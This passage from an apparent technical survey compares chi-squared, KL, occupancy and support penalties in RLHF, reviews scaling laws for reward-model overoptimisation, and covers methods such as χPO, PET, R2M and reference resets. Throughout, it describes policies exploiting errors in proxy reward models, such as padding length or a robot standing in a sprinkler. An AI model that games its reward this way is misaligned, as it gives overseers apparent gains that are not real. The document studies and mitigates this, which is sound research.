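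Huang and colleagues turned this into a training method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO). It changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm in the loss with a function $\phi$. If $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the ratios $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the preferred and the rejected response, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\tau\,\phi(u_w) - \tau\,\phi(u_l)\big), \qquad \phi(u) = u + \log u.$$

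DPO uses $\phi(u) = \log u$. The extra $u$ comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm remains because a pure chi-squared penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, where the formula linking rewards to probabilities no longer holds. The method also clips the difference between the two terms, since the ratio for a long response can be very large. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) includes a variant of its own method that uses the same sum of KL and chi-squared.

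With $n$ preference pairs, χPO's policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies the following bound with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the developer chooses $\tau$ well for a given comparison policy $\pi'$:

$$J(\pi') - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V_{\max}\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi')\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$J$ is the true expected reward, which lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$ for every response. $V_{\max}$ bounds the differences in reward that the policy's probabilities imply, and $\Pi$ is the set of policies that training can choose from. $C(\pi')$ involves only the comparison policy, so χPO can compete with any policy that the reference covers well, even if other policies in $\Pi$ could exploit errors. The guarantees for ordinary DPO and PVO instead depend on the worst-covered policy in $\Pi$.

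The proof works because the penalty grows faster than the error it must offset. If $\varepsilon$ is the typical reward error under the reference policy, an overrated policy can gain at most about $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ from errors, while the penalty subtracts about $\tau C/2$. The difference never exceeds $\varepsilon^2/(2\tau)$, however large $C$ is. A KL penalty grows too slowly to cancel the error in this way.

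The bound is far too loose to predict results for a real model. With $R_{\max} = 5$, the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is about 22,000, and the number of pairs needed grows with its square. Huang and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley-Terry model. The theorem also assumes that the reference policy generated all the pairs, so it doesn't apply directly when the behaviour policy $\beta$ is different.

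An example from the same paper illustrates the theorem. Response $a_0$ has reference probability 1/2 and a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses have probability $1/(2n)$ each, one with a reward of 1 and the other, the bad one, with a reward of 0. A fourth response, also with reward 0, makes up the rest. For large $n$, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in $n$ pairs, in which case the reward model may swap their scores. If it does, and $n = 10{,}000$, a KL penalty at $\tau = 0.05$ gives the bad rare response 69% of the probability. Raising $\tau$ to 0.11 gives $a_0$ 98%, but at $\tau = 0.3$ $a_0$ gets only 84%. A pure chi-squared penalty gives the bad rare response only 2.5% even at $\tau = 0.001$. KL therefore also works in this version, but it needs careful tuning. Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which no $\tau$ works for DPO.

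Their experiment with Pythia 1B on TL;DR, judged by GPT-4o, shows the same difference in robustness. The table gives win rates (%) averaged over three seeds.

| $\tau$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual DPO setting (first row), the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO does better when the penalty is weak or training is long, and its policy also stayed closer to the reference in KL at the same $\tau$. Some of this is because χPO adds a second penalty to DPO's, so the total penalty is stronger at the same $\tau$. The experiment used one small model and no online reinforcement learning.

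### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a weaker assumption than a nearly correct reward model. They require only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation, $r$, on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They then say that reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the reference policy's. Their main theorem limits how far this can go. In RLHF, with each response treated as one action, it reads

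$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac1r\left(\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\big(C(\pi)-1\big)}\right).$$

The standard deviations $\sigma$ are those under the reference policy. If the proxy reward rises by more than the square-root term, the true reward must have risen too.

In the two-token problem, $r$ is 0.41. At $\tau = 1$, the theorem guarantees that the best chi-squared policy gains at least 0.06 in true reward, and the actual gain is 0.11. For the best KL policy at the same $\tau$, the theorem guarantees only a loss of at most 1.39, and the actual loss is 0.95. A developer who knew $r$ could accept the chi-squared policy and distrust the KL policy.

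The correlation $r$ is difficult to estimate. Suppose the developer asks people to rate 100 responses from the reference policy. There is a 61% chance that "B z" isn't among them, in which case the proxy and the ratings agree perfectly. The estimated correlation is then 1, the square-root term vanishes, and the formula wrongly implies that every gain in proxy reward is real. The theorem handles rare errors correctly only if the estimate of $r$ reflects them.

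The choice between action and occupancy penalties matters much more outside text generation. Suppose the reference policy moves from a good state to a bad one with probability 1% per step, and a new policy with probability 2%. The KL divergence between their action choices in the good state is only 0.004 nats, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the share of time in the bad state can rise from a half to two thirds. Laidlaw and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that no f-divergence penalty on average action choices can guarantee an improvement in every environment.

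They tested the penalties in five environments, each with a known way to exploit the proxy:

- In traffic control, the proxy is average speed, and a car can raise it by blocking the on-ramp so that motorway traffic flows freely.
- In pandemic control, the proxy leaves out the political cost of decisions.
- In glucose control, the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- In RLHF, a 70-million-parameter reward model is the proxy for one with 8 billion parameters.
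- In a small grid world, a robot that should water tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered.

The table shows the median true reward over five seeds, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
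| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

In glucose control, action penalties prevented disaster but did not improve on the reference policy, while occupancy penalties improved on it greatly. A slightly smaller dose looks harmless on its own, but repeated small reductions can move a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

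The RLHF column is less decisive because chi-squared beat KL by 0.13 points, while KL's results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds. Chi-squared varied less between seeds and worked over a wider range of penalty strengths, which matters because a developer normally can't tune the strength against the true reward. Both penalties were added to PPO's loss rather than to the reward, so the results may also depend on how the loss estimates each divergence, as they do for GRPO's KL term.

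Occupancy could become more important for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, because the states the policy reaches then depend on more than its token choices. In those settings, Laidlaw and colleagues need a second network to estimate the ratio of the two policies' occupancies, whereas in ordinary RLHF the language models' probabilities give that ratio exactly.

### An error inside the preference data

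The "B z" error concerns a response that annotators never saw. A reward model can also learn a wrong rule from responses they did see, such as that longer responses are better. Suppose the lengths of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50, and the reward model adds 0.01 points per token although people don't care about length.

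At $\tau = 1$, the best policy writes about 25 extra tokens under KL and 24 under chi-squared. At $\tau = 0.1$, it writes 250 extra tokens under KL but only 78 under chi-squared. Only about three in ten million of the reference policy's responses reach 450 tokens, so under a weak KL penalty, even a reward-model error on responses within the data can lead the policy to write responses far outside it.

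Chi-squared does better here only because it is stronger than KL at the same $\tau$. Suppose that real quality also varies, independently of length, and affects the score just as much. Under either penalty, at any strength, the multiplier depends only on the total score, so by symmetry the best policy gains as many standard deviations of length as of quality. If a developer adjusts $\tau$ until both penalties give the same gain in quality, both also give the same increase in length. But for "B z", chi-squared gives a better result than KL even when each has its best setting.

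Support gives the least protection against a reward model's bias toward long responses. If every token in a long response is supported and there is no other penalty, the best supported policy writes the longest response it can. BSPO avoided this in Dai and colleagues' tests, perhaps with help from its KL penalty. To remove the bias, a developer has to change the reward, for example with a length correction like RFPO's or with new comparisons between long and short answers of equal quality.

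| Restraint | Overrated response outside the data ("B z") | Taste for length inside the data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Prevents it only when strong enough to block most real gains | Limits it in proportion to real gains | Needs careful tuning |
| Chi-squared | Limits it well if the response is rare under the reference policy | Limits it in proportion to real gains | Holds back rare good responses; can make training unstable |
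| Occupancy | In text, the same as the divergence it uses | In text, the same as the divergence it uses | Needs an extra network when the environment is random |
| Support | Prevents it if the estimate of $\beta$ is right | Doesn't limit it | Excludes good responses that the data happen to miss |

### What stronger restraints cost

If z deserved its score of 6, the restraints that work best against "B z" would do the most harm. At $\tau = 1$, the true reward would be 3.03 with KL and 1.57 with chi-squared, while the supported policy would get 2. Chi-squared is especially strict with long text. With rewards that span 5 points and $\tau = 0.05$, no response can become more than 101 times as likely as under the reference policy. Over 300 tokens, that allows an average increase of about 1.5% per token.

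Chi-squared penalties can also make training unstable. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Simple Policy Optimization (SPO), which replaces PPO's clip with a chi-squared penalty on distance from the sampler. The penalty's effect on a token's gradient grows with the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, so one rare token can dominate an update. Such tokens are common enough to matter, since 7.8% of the tokens sampled from a 30-billion-parameter model had a probability of 1% or less. SPO and GRPO were generally unstable in these tests and often collapsed with low-precision arithmetic.

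Yao and colleagues instead penalise the squared absolute change in a token's probability. This kept training stable and matched or beat the other methods' best accuracy. But the penalty is the same for a token that goes from 1% to 11% as for one that goes from 50% to 60%. That suits the maths problems with checked answers that they used, but with a learned reward model it would have the same drawback for rare tokens as BPO's token weights. So a measure that keeps updates stable may be a poor choice for limiting total drift, and developers may need a different measure for each purpose.

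Even an ordinary KL penalty can reduce performance somewhat. *iADD* (2026), a study of image generators, found that the penalty reduced reward exploitation but gave a worse balance of reward and diversity than the study's own method without KL.

A developer can also combine restraints by measuring chi-squared from an estimate of the behaviour policy $\beta$ instead of from the reference. If the estimated probability of z after B is 0.00001, producing z there 10% of the time adds about 0.9 nats to the KL divergence from $\beta$ but about 1,000 to the coverage coefficient. Chi-squared would then act almost like a support restraint on z, while still limiting how far the policy can shift towards long responses. Like BSPO, this approach would depend on an accurate estimate of $\beta$ for rare tokens.

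## How far can the policy move before reward gains stop being real?

Developers have to decide how much divergence from the reference policy to allow, whichever measure they penalise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the limit for KL in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and much of the later work on the question starts from their curves.

### The rise and fall of gold reward

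Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the winner. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the proxies with PPO. Most runs had no KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point.

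Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Gold reward first rose with $d$ and later fell, and a simple formula fitted the results well:

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

Reward starts at zero and is measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficient $a$ reflects the early gains and $b$ the later losses. The slope, $a - b\log d - b$, is zero at $d^* = e^{a/b-1}$, where the gold reward is $b\,d^*$.

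With illustrative values of $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, gold reward peaks at 0.90 at a KL divergence of 20 nats and is back to zero at 148 nats. If $b$ is 0.15 instead, the peak rises to 1.55 and moves to 106 nats. With PPO, $a$ was about the same for every proxy size and $b$ fell as the proxy grew. A moderately better reward model can therefore allow several times as much KL divergence before gold reward peaks, so no single KL limit is safe for every reward model.

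The peak is broad, though, so stopping somewhat early loses little gold reward. Under this formula, a policy at half the best KL gets 95% of the maximum gold reward, and one at twice the best KL gets 92%, whatever $a$ and $b$ are.

KL is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, follows a different curve, $d(a - bd)$, and needs far less KL than PPO for the same gain. A larger policy hardly changed the limit, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL.

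Gao and colleagues added KL penalties of various strengths and found that, at any given KL, a penalty increased the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged. The penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL, which had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

The team attributes the fall in gold reward mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution, which Dai and colleagues also emphasise, because independent, normally distributed noise would not cause a fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus such noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for noise, but gold reward would keep rising. It would rise half as much as the proxy if the gold reward and the noise had equal variances.

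### What later work confirmed and changed

The formula also holds without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

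Other experiments show that the curve of reward against KL divergence depends on the method and reward model. KLQ and PPO had nearly the same trade-off between reward and KL, but gold reward kept rising under BSPO at divergences where it had begun to fall under KL-penalised PPO.

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but not by a simple rule. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a rule for larger datasets. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, no policy can gain more than

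$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit comes from KL alone. The second holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data contain no information about the rest. A policy can do no better than pick the highest-reward response among the relevant ones that were compared, and the expected maximum of $n$ normal variables grows only as $\sqrt{2\log n}$.

If $p = 0.001$ and $M = 100{,}000$, the data limit is 5.3 nats and the largest possible gain is $3.3\sigma$. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit by only 0.69 nats and the largest possible gain by about 6%.

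The independence assumption is strong, since a reward model is useful because one comparison teaches it about similar responses, so the experiments are more important evidence. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs, and the team recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy could reach through best-of-$n$ sampling. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. The returns clearly diminish strongly, but their exact form is uncertain because a curve in $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%.

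Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ sampling and exponential tilting, not policy training. Their largest $n$, 8,192, corresponds to a KL divergence of only 8 nats. PPO needs more KL for the same reward gain, so a developer can't apply their KL budget directly to PPO.

### A policy that drifted far and stayed good

If over-optimisation comes from errors in the reward, correcting those errors should make drift from the reference policy harmless. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* with PET, a method that lowers the reward model's scores where the preference data allow it.

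PET starts from an ordinary reward model. For each prompt, a fixed SFT model writes 64 responses and the reward model picks its favourite. Training then reduces

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{best-of-}n}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R(x,y)\big] + w\, L_{\text{pref}}(R),$$

where $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual loss on preference pairs and $w$ is its weight. The first two terms lower the favourite's score relative to an ordinary response, and the last term resists if the lower score would contradict the annotators. The reward model picks a new favourite after each update, so it can't fix one overrated response and leave the next.

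In the two-token problem, "B z" would appear in about 27% of groups of 64 and win each of those groups, although no comparison involving z would support its score. "A d" would be the most likely winner in the other groups, and the preference data do support its advantage over "A c".

Xu and colleagues then trained Pythia 1B on TL;DR using PPO, with and without a KL penalty. They used a 32-billion-parameter language model to compare the resulting summaries with human ones.

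| Reward model | With KL penalty: win rate (KL) | Without: win rate (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| After PET | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

With the ordinary reward model, removing the KL penalty ruined the policy. After PET, the policy reached a KL divergence of 114 nats from the reference and still wrote summaries as good as those of the best penalised policy. A high KL divergence is therefore not harmful in itself.

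The extra 100 nats weren't useful here either. They gained 0.6 percentage points over ordinary PPO with a penalty, and the results have no error margins. Xu and colleagues argue that KL penalties exclude good policies, and their test on film reviews supports this better. The task was to continue a review with positive sentiment. The model that had labelled the preferences also judged the continuations, so its score was the true reward. PET followed by PPO scored 98.3, DPO 95.0 and KL-penalised PPO 91.8.

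The theorem guarantees that best-of-$n$ sampling with the pessimistic reward does nearly as well as with any other reward model, provided that the data cover the resulting policy. It doesn't apply to PPO. Best-of-64 sampling stays within 3.2 nats of the SFT model, so PPO at 114 nats was producing responses far from those that PET had corrected. PPO's good result is encouraging, but it depends on the reward model generalising to those responses.

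### Updating the reward model as the policy moves

Another way to correct the reward is to update it during policy training. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new human comparisons and retraining the reward model in each of $k$ rounds. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances $d$ add up across rounds, the final gold reward increases by $b\,d\log k$. In the illustrative example, four rounds covering the same total distance would raise gold reward from 0.90 to 2.14. They didn't test this prediction and expected it to fail for very short rounds.

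*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model without new human labels, which are expensive. R2M feeds the policy's internal activations for each response into the reward model through a small attention module. After each policy update, the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in a group become a new preference pair. R2M trains only the attention module and the scoring layer on these pairs, so the updates need little compute.

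The table compares R2M with other reward models under RLOO training. It gives win rates (%) for Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2 and Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 30.2 | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Trained further before RLOO, then frozen | 32.2 | 30.5 | 67.3 |
| Only the scoring layer updated | 31.8 | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| R2M | 38.2 | 34.5 | 81.6 |

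Replacing the policy's activations with random noise lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 26.4%, so the activations carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6% with Llama 3 8B as the policy, and to 77.4% with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The R2M policies moved further from the reference than those trained with the frozen reward model, but performed better.

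The labels still come from the reward model's own scores. If "B z" turned up in a group, it would get the highest score, become the winner of the new pair and probably score even higher afterwards. Huang and colleagues didn't track a gold reward during training, so their results show better final policies but not where over-optimisation would begin. Their training objective also kept a KL term.

### Losing the best response at a low KL

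PET's policy drifted far without harm, but a policy can also stay close in KL and still lose something valuable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe such a case, which they call coverage collapse, in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. Coverage here means how many responses a developer would have to sample, on average, to see one of the best.

Their example has one prompt and three kinds of response. Training succeeds when the expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of 1.

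| Response | Probability under the reference policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/6 | 1 |
| Near-best | 1/3 | $1 - 3\varepsilon$ |
| Worthless (about $1/\varepsilon$ of them) | 1/2 in total | 0 |

The policy has a separate logit for each response. Plain policy gradient (REINFORCE), with exact gradients and no KL term, changes each logit in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big[R(y) - J(\pi)\big],$$

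where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected reward. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is 0.083 for the best response at the start and 0.166 for the near-best one. The near-best response has almost the same reward but twice the probability, so its logit rises twice as fast. Its lead then compounds.

Huang and colleagues prove that the best response's probability falls to roughly $e^{-1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}$ before training can succeed, while the expected reward rises at every step of the fall. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, their bounds imply a probability below 1 in 387. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, it is below 1 in 10 billion, and training needs at least 57 billion steps at the largest learning rate the theorem allows. The best response has a slightly higher reward, but its update is multiplied by its tiny probability. In practice, sampled batches would almost never contain it.

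Best-of-$n$ sampling from the reference policy has no such difficulty, since it finds the best response in six attempts on average.

A KL penalty toward the reference doesn't prevent the collapse, because $\tau$ can be at most about $2.2\varepsilon$ if the policy is to succeed at all, and a penalty that weak doesn't stop the decline. You can't detect the problem from the KL divergence either, because it increases little when a policy abandons a response. A policy that always writes the near-best response is only $\log 3$, or 1.1 nats, from the reference. The optimal policy under a weak KL penalty does favour the best response, but gradient ascent reaches it extremely slowly.

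In the example, the collapse loses very little reward, since a policy stuck on the near-best response at $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ scores 0.9997. The loss matters more if a small difference in score reflects a large difference in quality, or if later training with a better reward model would need the response that has disappeared. The theorem is about REINFORCE, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether PPO's clipping alone could prevent the collapse.

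### Resetting the reference

The proposed remedy is to reset the reference policy repeatedly. In each round, the current policy becomes the reference and the algorithm solves a problem with a strong KL penalty. If it solves every round exactly, the updates are the same as KLPO's for whole responses. Each round then multiplies the best response's probability by the largest factor, so that probability never falls. The strong penalty also keeps each round's solution close to its starting point, so gradient steps can reach it more easily.

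Real training solves each round only approximately. Suppose the original model needs $N$ samples on average to produce a best response. If every round is solved accurately enough, $T$ rounds bring the expected reward within $\tau\log(2N)/T$ of the maximum. For most prompts, every intermediate policy also produces a best response at least half as often as the original model did. In the example, $N = 6$, so with $\tau = 1$, 249 rounds are enough to get within 0.01 of the maximum.

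Each of those 249 policies would have to be within about $6 \times 10^{-9}$ nats of the exact solution, which is extreme given that developers commonly take one to four gradient steps per batch. The proofs that specific algorithms can meet this standard assume a simplified policy that learns only how to weight fixed features of each response, and a reward that is a weighted sum of the same features. The proofs also treat a whole response as one action.

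Huang and colleagues also take the reward as given, which matters most for RLHF. As with KLPO, the effects of the rounds accumulate, so 249 rounds at $\tau = 1$ have the same exact solution as a single penalty of strength 0.004 toward the original model. In the two-token problem, the method would protect the probability of "B z" as the "best response". Resets help the policy reach the highest reward reliably, which is useful when the reward is right but removes a safeguard when it is wrong.

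### Training without a fixed reference

Several recent training recipes have dropped the fixed reference. Huang and colleagues' survey of practice lists DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two open systems for training reasoning models, as using no KL penalty. ProRL and DeepSeek-R1 reset the reference periodically. ProRL reports that a penalty toward a fixed reference can come to dominate the loss and slow learning. EMA Policy Gradient uses a moving average of the policy's weights as its reference, and training for the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models used the current policy.

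Most of this work concerns reasoning, where a program can check the answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes such rewards as reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy. A program can still miss errors, as when unit tests fail to catch a bug, but more persuasive wording won't make it accept a wrong number. With a learned reward, wording and length can change the score without improving the answer.

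Drift is also more limited when the reward is only 0 or 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as the penalty weight $\tau$ approaches zero, the best KL-penalised policy approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers. If the reference model is right a quarter of the time, this limiting policy has a KL divergence of only 1.4 nats from it. But when $\tau$ is exactly zero, every policy that gives only correct answers is optimal, including one that repeats a single solution. A small penalty can therefore help preserve variety even with a perfect checker.

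When Xu and colleagues removed the penalty with a learned reward, PPO's win rate fell from 40.2% to 7.2%. Changing the reference is easier to justify when there is new evidence about the reward, as when DeepSeekMath resets the reference while retraining the reward model. Resetting on a fixed schedule with the same reward model just lets the policy exploit the same errors further.

### What to track besides KL

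The most informative measurement is to have people or a stronger judge make new comparisons between the current policy's responses and those from earlier checkpoints. Gao and colleagues saw the proxy reward keep rising after the gold reward had peaked, so you can't find the turning point from the training curve alone. The comparisons can be infrequent. If Gao and colleagues' formula holds, checking each time the KL doubles would find a checkpoint within about 2% of the best gold reward, apart from noise in the judgements.

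The same comparisons can test the reward model. Its accuracy on the original test set may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the text it now scores, since Dai and colleagues found their proxy reward model much less reliable on responses with unsupported tokens. A developer can also track how often such tokens appear, because they became much more common in those experiments when over-optimisation began.

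Developers need to measure coverage separately, because neither reward nor KL shows when it is collapsing. They could keep a set of good responses to fixed prompts and record their probability under each checkpoint. For problems with checkable answers, they could instead track the share that the model solves at least once in many attempts.

Response length can reveal over-optimization even at a small KL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that smaller models and policies with smaller KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length. A narrow spread of reward scores among responses to one prompt can be another warning sign. In the R2M experiments, Huang and colleagues found that these scores became nearly identical late in training. Because GRPO divides by their standard deviation, it can then turn small errors in the reward model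 into full-sized updates.

Developers who reset the reference should also keep measuring KL from the original model, because the total drift can grow even when the divergence from the latest reference stays small in every round.
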